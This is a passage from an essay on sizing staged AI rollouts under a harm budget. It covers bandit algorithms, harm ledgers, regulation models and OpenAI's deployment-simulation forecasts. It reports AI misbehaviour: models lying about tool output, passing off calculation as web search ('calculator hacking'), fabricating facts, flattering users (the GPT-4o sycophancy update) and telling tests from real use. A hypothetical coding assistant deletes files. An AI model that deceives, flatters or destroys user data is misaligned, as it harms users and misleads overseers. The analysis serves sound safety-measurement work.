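|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandit | After every exposure, ΣX_s ≥ (1 − α) × the old model's total | Lowest regret |
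| Bandit with knapsacks | Stop when the use of any resource i exceeds B_i | Highest reward before the stop |
| Survival bandit | Stop when ΣX_s ≤ −B | Highest reward, with ruin ending the experiment |
| Safe A/B test | Stop when ΣX_s ≤ μ_old · t − C | Lowest chance of picking the wrong version |
| Ramp algorithm | P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ | Most treated users |

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) starts with an invented web company that wants to try new page designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time, so α is 0.1. Each use of the old design adds to an allowance for experiments. If the old design earns one point per visit, 10,000 visits create an allowance of 1,000 points. The algorithm picks the design with the highest plausible average, then checks whether the allowance could turn negative in a plausible bad case. If it could, the visitor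 gets the old design. The paper also shows that enforcing the limit only at the end, as Li and colleagues do, would not improve the guarantee on regret.

An allowance that grows with use suits revenue but is a poor fit for harm. It would let a company with a billion users do far more damage than a small one, simply because people kept using its old model without trouble. A harm budget does not grow for that reason. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) comes closer to such a budget by adding a fixed reserve R₀ to the allowance. When α is close to zero, the reserve is almost the whole allowance and works much like a harm budget. In that paper, data from before deployment improve the estimates but do not increase the allowance, which would be a sensible rule for a developer's offline tests too. However, the limit applies to expected rewards,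 so outcomes that turn out worse by chance do not count against it.

Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, treat a budget as a stock of supplies. Each choice brings a reward and uses up some amount of one or more resources, and the process stops when any of them runs out. One of their examples is a shop trying out prices with a limited stock. For harm, this has one clear advantage over the ramp algorithm, which is that consumption is never negative, so one user's gain cannot offset another user's loss.

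However, the best policy uses as much of the stock as it can. Suppose that model A brings one point of benefit per exposure and uses one unit of a budget for deleted files, while model B does the same with a budget for leaked passwords. Each budget has 100 units. Either model alone brings 100 points before its budget runs out, and alternating between them brings 200, so the best policy alternates until both budgets are gone. That makes sense for a shop, where unsold stock is wasted, but a developer would rather finish a rollout with most of its harm budget unused.

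In a survival bandit, running out of budget is a disaster. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, imagine a medical trial that must stop as soon as the total reward falls to −B, a limit that an ethics committee might set in advance. They prove that with a small fixed budget, no policy can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of patients. Suppose that each treatment adds or subtracts one point, that B is 5, and that even the best treatment fails 40% of the time. Under any policy, there is at least about a 1% chance that the first five patients all do badly, which stops the trial and loses everything it could have gained from the rest. That potential gain grows in proportion to the number of patients planned for the trial, so the expected loss does too.

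Riou and colleagues respond by reducing the probability of ruin as far as they can, and *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) lets the experimenter choose how strongly to avoid it. Li and colleagues have a very similar concern. But survival bandits count reward from zero, so patients who get worse use up the budget even if they would have been just as ill on the standard treatment. Survival bandits also have no safe option to fall back on, whereas the developer in a staged rollout can return to the old model, which by definition adds nothing to the harm being counted.

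The closest match to a harm budget is the limit in *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget*, a conference talk by Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2022). They compare several new versions with an old one and stop when the new versions' total falls a fixed amount C below what the old one would have earned. If the old version averages 5 points and C is 500, the experiment stops after 1,000 exposures if the new versions' total is down to 4,500. This limit counts harm relative to the old model, and the budget does not grow with use. Unlike Li and colleagues, whose ramp algorithm has to estimate the old version's average, Si and colleagues assume that average is known and put no limit on the probability of using up the budget.

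They want the smallest chance of choosing the wrong version at the end, so their aim is not low regret either. They find that a tight budget changes how to do this. When outcomes vary equally under all versions, the best version should get at least as large a share of the users as it would without a budget, probably because it loses less and so delays the stop. The ideal shares depend on the true averages, which a developer would not know in advance. The closest match to the harm budget in this literature therefore comes from research on picking the best option, which does not measure success by regret.

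Li and colleagues review earlier work on budgeted and risk-averse bandits but leave out conservative and survival bandits. They do acknowledge that bandits for clinical trials have a different purpose, which is to maximise the treatment effect while exploring the options, "rather than rapidly ramping up experiments".

### An uneven contest with Thompson sampling

To show that ordinary bandits do not suit the task, Li and colleagues tested one. Thompson sampling gives each user an option with the probability that it is the best one, judged by the data so far. If the new model has a 30% chance of being better, 30% of users get it. They used a variant from clinical trials that treats a share

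p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)

of the users, where p is the probability that the new version is better and c is a tuning parameter. At c = 1 this is plain Thompson sampling. A smaller c pulls the share towards one half, and a larger c pushes it towards whichever version is ahead.

Li and colleagues tested the main existing alternative to their method on the simulated version that starts out two points worse and improves, and on the LinkedIn release. In both cases, the alternative started too fast when c was small and grew too slowly when c was large. It also overspent the budget in the simulation. They concluded that their method "significantly outperforms" the alternative.

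The overspending is unsurprising because the formula has no term for a budget, and the paper's own caption describes the model as "not budget-aware". The result does show that Thompson sampling alone cannot enforce a harm budget, which is useful to a developer considering it for that purpose. It doesn't show which method learns faster or gives users better outcomes at equal risk.

The priors also differed in strength. In the simulations, the ramp algorithm's prior had a variance of 100, which carries about as much weight as a tenth of one user's outcome. Thompson sampling's prior for each version had an expected loss of two points and a variance of 0.05, which carries as much weight as 200 users' outcomes. Li and colleagues chose this prior so that the ramp could start cautiously, and it was accurate for the first stage. The new version then improved, but the prior kept pulling the estimate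 back down.

It also explains much of the erratic behaviour. Under this prior, p starts at about one in eight billion. Among the first 500 users, nobody would get the new version with c = 1, about 5 would with c = 0.2, about 46 with c = 0.1, and about 121 with c = 0.05. No sensible value of c can make up for a starting belief that extreme. The prior was wrong for the LinkedIn data, where it put the new feature's average outcome at −2, while actual averages lay between 0.23 and 0.40 with either version.

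A fairer test would give both methods the same prior and the same ruin limit, for instance by reducing the Thompson share whenever it exceeded what the limit allowed. It would then compare their speed and the users' total outcomes. Thompson sampling may not be the strongest baseline, since Che and colleagues found that random assignment on a well-chosen schedule can beat it in short experiments with few batches.

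### When "bandit" would be the right word

Suppose a company has four candidate versions of a customer-service model. It draws a version at random for each conversation, and within an hour it knows whether the customer still needed a human. A bad answer wastes a few minutes of the customer's time, and the next conversation can go to another version. The company wants to find the best candidate and stop using the others soon, because each conversation with a weaker version is a small, avoidable loss. Regret measures these losses, and the company could add a harm budget as a safety limit. If the new versions stay on offer for only a week or two, the company also has to weigh exploration against the time left to benefit from it, as Che and colleagues do.

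In a flagship release, by contrast, the developer usually has one candidate and must decide how quickly to widen access to it, if at all. Rollback cannot undo all of the harm. The developer also does not want an algorithm to decide by itself to give everybody the new model.

"Sequential experiment with a ruin constraint" describes the method better than "bandit" does. Each stage depends on the results of the earlier ones, and Li and colleagues prove a result about the ruin constraint. The longer name also doesn't suggest that the method will find the best model, or stop using a bad one while budget remains. Other experiments, such as sequential tests and drug trials that look for a safe dose, share this structure without being called bandits.

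### One release, two first stages

The framing can change the size of a stage. Suppose a rollout has two stages, with 2,000 users in the first. The developer knows from long use that the old model averages 0 points. It expects the new one to average −1, with a standard deviation of 2, which leaves a 31% chance that the new model is better. Individual outcomes have a variance of 10, the harm budget is 500, and the ruin tolerance is 5%, or about 2.5% per stage.

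For the ramp algorithm, the first stage is the largest m that satisfies

500 − m ≥ 1.954 · √(4m² + 20m),

which is 99 users.

A developer that wants the highest total reward reasons differently. In the second stage, all N users will get whichever model then looks better. The expected total for both stages is therefore

−m + N · E[max(0, posterior mean)].

The first term is the expected loss from treating m people now. The second is the benefit of choosing well later. Before the first stage, the posterior mean is itself uncertain, with a mean of −1 and a variance of 16m/(4m + 10). The variance rises with m because a larger first stage is more likely to change the developer's mind. The best m depends on how many people the later choice will affect:

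| Users in the second stage | First stage, ramp algorithm | First stage, bandit | Chance that the bandit's first stage uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 28 | below 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 92 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 295 | 37% |

The ramp algorithm treats 99 people in every row because its condition does not contain N. The bandit's first stage roughly triples each time N grows tenfold, in line with the earlier Bayesian work that Perchet and colleagues cite, where the size of the first of two batches is of order √T. With 1,000 later users, the developer learns enough from 28 people, and treating another 71 would cause more expected harm than the extra precision would justify. With 100,000, a wrong choice later would affect so many people that a large first stage is worthwhile, even though it is likely to do harm.

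In that last case, though, treating 295 people instead of 99 raises the expected total by only about 1%, and it raises the chance of using up the budget in the first stage from 2.4% to 37%. Anyone who thinks of the budget as a real limit on harm would choose the smaller number.

The two methods also differ in the second stage. Suppose the first 99 users average −1, as the developer expected. The estimate is now much more precise, and the bandit gives the new model to nobody. The ramp algorithm has an estimated 401 points of budget left and gives the new model to another 210 people, even though the model is estimated to be a point worse for each of them. A developer might still want that stage to measure the harm more precisely or to test a repair, but would have to justify it on grounds that are not part of the algorithm.

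## What the harm budget counts and who sets it

A developer has to decide what a point measures before it can set a harm budget of 500 points. Points could measure how many people get the new model, how many incidents it causes, or how much damage those incidents do.

### Users, incidents or damage

Suppose a company releases an update to its coding assistant in stages, each twice as large as the last. The assistant sometimes deletes files without permission. Users can usually restore them from a backup, and the company gives each of these incidents 1 point. Occasionally the assistant destroys a database that has no backup, which the company rates at 100 points. For now, the company counts every incident under the new model, even if the old model would have caused it too.

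| After stage | Exposures | Incidents | Databases lost | Damage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 13 | 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 30 | 4 | 426 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 63 | 6 | 657 |

A budget of 300 damage points runs out in the third stage, and a budget of 50 incidents runs out in the fourth. A cap of 20,000 exposures would let a fifth stage begin, with 5,000 users instead of 16,000. The order in which the budgets run out depends on the kind of harm. If users could have restored every deleted file, the damage budget would have lasted for about 71,000 exposures, far longer than the other two.

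A cap on exposures doesn't require the company to measure harm, so it limits even harms the company can't detect. But it stops a harmless update at the same point as a dangerous one. A cap on incidents requires the company to define an incident and find most of them, and it counts a lost database the same as a restored file. A damage budget corrects that by weighting incidents by severity, but the weights are a matter of judgement. If the company had rated a lost database at 20 points, it would have used only 177 points after four stages and could have continued the rollout. If there is no upper limit on how bad an incident can be, a single incident may also outweigh all the rest.

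The company also has to choose the period the budget covers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal that borrows from older high-risk industries, recommends a limit of the form "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". A rollout's harm budget instead resets with each release. A developer that releases six models a year, each with a ruin tolerance of 5%, has about a 26% chance of at least one ruin if the rollouts are independent and each uses its full tolerance. Under an annual limit, the six releases would share one allowance.

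### When satisfied users pay for lost databases

Suppose the company lets gains offset losses, as the ramp algorithm does, and credits the update with a tenth of a point whenever a user is happier with it than with the old model. After 10,000 such exposures, the update has earned 1,000 points. If lost databases are the only harm, the original budget of 300 would have run out at the third loss, but with the credit it runs out at the thirteenth. A popular model can therefore destroy more databases before exhausting its budget than a less popular one with the same failure rate, and the people who lose their data may not be the ones who enjoyed using it.

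A ledger without offsets prevents this. Let h_new be the harm that a user suffers with the new model in one stage, and h_old the harm that the same user would have suffered with the old one. The cost of treating that user is

cost = max(0, h_new − h_old),

and the company adds up these costs over all treated users. Somebody who is better off adds zero, so their gain cannot pay for anyone else's loss. The extended version of the method by Li and colleagues can use this ledger, but it then needs a model of how the two outcomes go together in the same person, which nobody observes.

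No experiment, however large, can supply that missing information. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a test in which half the users shown each version of a website click on something. The data would look the same whether the change affected nobody or turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

Kallus proves how far the data can narrow the range. For a harm that either happens to a user or doesn't, let p_old and p_new be its rates under the two models. The share of people whom the new model harms and the old one would have spared is

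- at least max(0, p_new − p_old), and
- at most the smaller of p_new and 1 − p_old.

In the imagined rollout, 63 incidents in 15,000 exposures is a rate of 4.2 per thousand. Suppose the control group's rate is 3.2 per thousand, so the old model would have caused about 48 incidents among the same users, and suppose each incident affects a different person. Then the new model harmed between 15 and 63 people whom the old model would not have harmed. With a budget of 50, the company could be well within its limit or already over it.

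Knowing more about the users narrows the range only partly. Suppose that half are beginners, for whom the harm rate rose from 4 to 8 per thousand, and half are engineers, for whom it fell from 2.4 to 0.4. The overall rates are unchanged, but the new model must have harmed at least 30 additional beginners. The upper figure stays at 63 because the harm is rare in both groups.

The company has to make an assumption to choose a number within the range. If harm from one model were unrelated to harm from the other, nearly all 63 people would be newly harmed. The number would be 15 only if the new model also harmed everyone the old model would have harmed. That could be roughly true if incidents depend mostly on how risky the user's task is.

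Another weakness of the ledger is that it counts chance differences as harm when the outcome is a noisy score. Even an exact copy of the old model could exhaust the budget, because the same user has better and worse weeks. For two models that are equally good on average, with the outcome variance of 10 that Li and colleagues use in their simulations, chance differences use up an average of 1.8 points of the budget per user if a user's two outcomes are independent. A budget of 500 then runs out after about 280 users, or after about 630 if the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.8.

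A ledger that doesn't let benefits offset harms is therefore a poor fit for satisfaction scores. For serious incidents, the company could track each kind separately and compare its rate with the control group's. Neither higher satisfaction nor fewer leaked passwords could then offset more lost databases. A database saved for one person would still offset one lost for another, but the company could measure everything it needed for the comparison.

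### Harm the old model would also have caused

A company could report that a rollout had 63 incidents, or that it had 15 more than the old model would have caused. The smaller figure is better for deciding whether to continue, because stopping the rollout would not have prevented the other 48. Counting every incident can even lead the company to return to a worse model. If the old model caused ten incidents per thousand exposures and the new one caused four, the new model would use up a budget of 50 after 12,500 exposures, and a rollback would then expose people to more frequent harm.

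But if a company always subtracts the previous model's harm, the rate of harm can keep rising from one release to the next. Ten releases that each add one incident per thousand would raise the rate from 3.2 to 13.2 per thousand, and each might stay within its own budget. People harmed by the old model also have a complaint against the company, even if the new model would have harmed them too.

AI developers already rely heavily on comparisons of this kind when they assess catastrophic risks, and they call the difference from a baseline "marginal risk". The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends safety frameworks especially for models that add risk beyond what existing tools create. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers' results are hard to compare because they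 use different baselines, including human performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) finds that several developers measure risk relative to competitors and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

A developer can avoid the drift by tracking two figures. It would use the increase over the old model to decide on the next stage, and it would compare the total rate with a reference level that stays fixed across releases to judge whether the product is still acceptable.

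### What economists would limit

Economists have asked how far a regulator should let a risky technology spread while people are still learning about its harms. The answer differs across three recent models, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can release the AI fully or withdraw it. Use by some people harms others, the size of that harm is uncertain, and the developer is more optimistic about it than the regulator. When a test is worthwhile, its best size is

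κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the whole population and κ is the number of users who make the test certain to be informative. α, between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning something rises with the number of testers. Λ compares the expected future benefit of the information with the expected net harm from one more user now. With α = ½, doubling Λ makes the best test four times as large. The developer's Λ is higher than society's because it bears only part of the harm and expects less of it, so it wants a larger test.

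A tax equal to the harm actually done would solve the problem if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, but a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong expects to pay nothing and ignores the tax. The regulator could instead charge the tax in advance and adjust it to the developer's beliefs, but then the developer would gain by pretending to be more worried than it is. A cap on the number of test users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. After the test, the regulator approves the release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI.

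This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The newer result also holds only if the regulator can reverse the first release. Otherwise, a test has no value in the model, and the regulator either permits or forbids the release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example of such testing, although access was limited to selected users.

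Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose sectors adopt a new technology one after another. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. People learn about the risk as time passes without a disaster, and they learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. In the numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%. The best adoption path is slow at first and then accelerates. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%, because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster.

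In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on that by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The model assumes that people learn about the risks over time even if nobody uses the technology. That assumption is the weak point for a staged rollout, because if an assistant's faults appear only when people use it, the developer learns nothing by withholding it from everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Joshua Gans in which learning comes from use, and this can justify faster adoption as long as adoption is reversible.

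In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo model a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits while developing or deploying it. Each step is irreversible. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how fast, and wants the rule with the best worst-case result. That rule charges a fixed fee at the start and nothing more up to a certain level, and bans going beyond that level.

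The free range lets the developer respond to bad news. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, so the regulator agrees whenever the developer chooses to stop. The hard quota limits a developer who sees no disaster and becomes slightly more hopeful, enough to continue but not enough to convince a regulator with the same information. Without the quota, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The regulator may raise the quota later, but only when its own beliefs about safety change, whereas the ramp algorithm allows a larger stage whenever the developer's own estimates improve.

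Much of the case for an outside limit follows from the assumption, in all three models, that the developer or the adopting firms want to go further than the regulator does. The models limit the number of users, the sectors or the level of development, which a regulator can check more easily than harm. None of them contains a harm budget that a rollout uses up. In practice, a regulator could cap exposures while the developer ran a harm budget within that cap.

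### Consent and outside supervision

In the ramp algorithm, the company that gains from a faster rollout sets both the harm budget and the ruin tolerance. The losses fall on its users, and sometimes on people who have never used the model.

In medicine, several groups share this authority. Before a clinical trial, researchers explain the known risks to the participants, who normally have to consent and can leave at any time. An ethics committee reviews the plan. In large or risky trials, a monitoring board independent of the sponsor often examines the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it.

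A developer could ask for consent in a similar way. It could tell users that they may get a new model at an early stage, describe the main known faults, and let them keep the old one. It could then randomly choose who gets the new model from those who agreed. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires informed consent for some tests of high-risk systems under real-world conditions before they go on the market. Accepting a website's terms of use is a much weaker form of consent, because users rarely learn which version they have or what might go wrong.

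Consent can't protect a customer whose records are lost when someone else's AI assistant destroys a database. A board can take that customer into account if its members see the incident data and the company can't quietly overrule them. Few developers have published a comparable arrangement. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and seven scored zero on internal audit commitments. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores cover only written commitments, so actual practice may be better.

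Medicine is a less useful guide to the size of the budget. Li and colleagues know of no paper on clinical trials that sets a budget for adverse effects. Trials do have stopping rules for harm, and those that look for a safe dose often have a maximum acceptable rate of toxic reactions, but neither is the same as a limit on the total harm a trial may cause.

### The missing number

No leading AI developer appears to have published a numerical harm budget for deployment. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, compared developers' frameworks and found no consensus on what level of risk counts as acceptable.

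Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on them, as are OpenAI's "high" and "critical" categories. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and kept a list of worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A capability threshold serves a different purpose from a harm budget, because a model can cross the threshold without harming anybody or delete thousands of files while staying well below it.

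The law doesn't set a harm budget either. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but these thresholds determine which risks a framework must address, not how much harm a rollout may cause.

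This arrangement gives developers a reason to stay vague. A company that published a budget of 50 incidents and caused 60 would clearly have broken its promise, but a company that promised to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder to challenge. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB-53.

They also give two reasons for stating a limit openly. Every developer already accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't examine that level until the developer states it. A stated limit also shows when the developer later relaxes its standards. Both reasons also apply to ordinary harms. A company that gives a fallible assistant to a million people has accepted that some of them will lose files, even if it hasn't stated how many.

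The danger of a harm budget is that a product team with 400 points left may feel entitled to use them. The ramp algorithm encourages this because it makes each stage as large as the budget allows. The cap proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues has the same effect. In their model, every type of developer sells exactly as many licences as the regulator permits during the test. This is not a problem if the cap is right, but if the regulator sets it too high, an optimistic developer will still sell up to it.

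A developer can reduce this danger without hiding the number. It can require a separate reason for each new stage, such as a question the previous stage left open, and let unused budget lapse when the rollout ends. It can also investigate every incident and compensate the people harmed, starting with the first, since the people who lost the first two databases were harmed while the company was still within its budget.

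## Measuring harm before and during a rollout

The ramp algorithm needs numbers for harm to size each stage. The developer must supply a prior for the new model's harm rate before anyone has used it, and an outcome for every user after each stage. A company testing an advertising tool can take these outcomes from its sales records, but an AI developer usually has to work out from a conversation whether the model did any harm.

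Li and colleagues suggest that a developer with no evidence use a prior with a mean of zero and a large variance, which is why the ramp in the worked example started with only 13 users. To justify a larger start, the developer needs to know how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Most offline tests can't measure this, because testers choose the tasks for their difficulty. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that error rates on one such set of tasks "are not representative of average production traffic".

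### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating these rates before release, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
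2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer settles on a grader, a model that labels conversations for it. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast, and the developer freezes it.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

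Because the simulations use real conversations, the candidate model can hardly distinguish them from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99% to 100% of conventional test tasks.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and 9 categories of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output.

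Agents that use tools are harder to replay, since a candidate model with access to live systems could do the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools for 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. This model had access to the original task, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, which made its imitation so good that another model could pick out the real runs no better than by guessing.

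### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but these forecasts came too late to guide the first stage of a rollout.

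OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and measured rates across 60 combinations of category and model, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For nine kinds of harmful content, it also compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

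Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). It did better on larger changes, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

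The correlation of 0.91 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects that some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, whichever model is running. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, and using the old model's rates as the forecast would have given 0.87.

Some individual categories show how much the quality varied:

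| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browsing tool and presents it as a web search, was 21 times more common than forecast. The simulation also predicted the wrong direction of change. The score of 12 out of 13 excludes this error because OpenAI has no difficult-prompt test for calculator hacking to compare the forecast with.

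To find the cause of the large forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the errors persisted, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what it believes was the main difference, so newer forecasts may be more accurate.

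The rates also change over time, which is a harder problem. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the categories with the largest swings varied more between models. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of the variation. A developer that compares this week's new model with last month's old one can therefore mistake a change in traffic for a change in the model. A control group that uses the old model in the same week avoids this error.

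### What a 21-fold error does to the first stage

Suppose a developer has a budget of 50 cases of calculator hacking, counts every case under the new model, and expects each user to send 100 messages in a stage. With ten stages and a ruin tolerance of 5%, the expected number of cases plus 2.57 standard deviations must stay below 50. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, so the developer can afford to expect 34.8 cases. The size of the first stage then depends on the rate it assumes:

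| Assumed cases per 100,000 replies | Users in the first stage | Cases at the rate measured after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7, from the simulation | 20,470 | 720 |
| 11.0, from the previous model | 3,160 | 111 |
| 35.2, the measured rate | 990 | 35 |

A developer that trusted the simulation would have used up its harm budget 14 times over in one stage. A developer that assumed no change from the old model would also have exceeded the budget, but with far fewer cases of harm.

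A developer's prior should include some doubt about its forecast, but it is hard to decide how much. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a median factor of 1.5, a 21-fold error would occur about once in two million forecasts, yet one occurred in a set of 60. The normal distribution that Li and colleagues use for their prior is convenient, but a developer that sets its width from typical errors will badly underestimate how often large ones occur.

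The developer could instead plan the first stage as if the true rate were 21 times the forecast, which here means including 990 users. They would receive 99,000 replies, which should contain about 2 cases if the forecast is right and about 35 if the rate is the one OpenAI later measured. So even this small stage would reveal the forecasting error without exceeding the harm budget.

The figure of 100 messages per user needs the same caution. OpenAI's forecasts are rates per reply, but the algorithm needs an outcome for each user at each stage. People who pay $200 a month for early access probably use the model heavily. If they sent 500 messages each, 990 of them would encounter 174 cases instead of 35.

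An outside board could roughly check a developer's prior using public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of the resulting estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Outsiders normally can't see a model's private reasoning, but withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work than in the others. A board could therefore use this method to catch a far too optimistic prior for a chatbot, but it would learn little about a coding agent.

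### The update that users preferred

As the rollout proceeds, real outcomes gradually outweigh the prior. This corrects a bad forecast, but if the outcomes are measured badly, the developer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate with each additional user. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this problem.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers built many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

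The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. It sounded too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers had found the behaviour slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores on other tests, and it went with the scores.

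The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

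OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked good alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B tests also measured those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on tests that measure approval, whether or not it has become more helpful, so these tests were poorly suited to reveal that the training had gone too far.

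A harm budget based on the same metrics would not have helped OpenAI. Suppose the points in the worked ramp measure satisfaction. The 13 users in the first stage average 6 points and the control group averages 5, so the algorithm gives the new version to 250 people in the second stage, the most it allows. If flattery also does each user 3 points of harm that the satisfaction score doesn't measure, the apparent gain of 1 point per user is actually a loss of 2.

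If the averages hold, after two stages the developer will have recorded growth in the budget from 500 points to 763, when the rollout has actually done 526 points of damage and exceeded its limit. If the score had included the flattery, the second stage would have had 103 users. A larger test on the same metric would only have made the developer more confident that the rollout was going well.

Daily return is a particularly ambiguous metric because people may come back to an assistant that helps them or to one they depend on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report on a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, a rise in return rates isn't evidence that a model is harmless.

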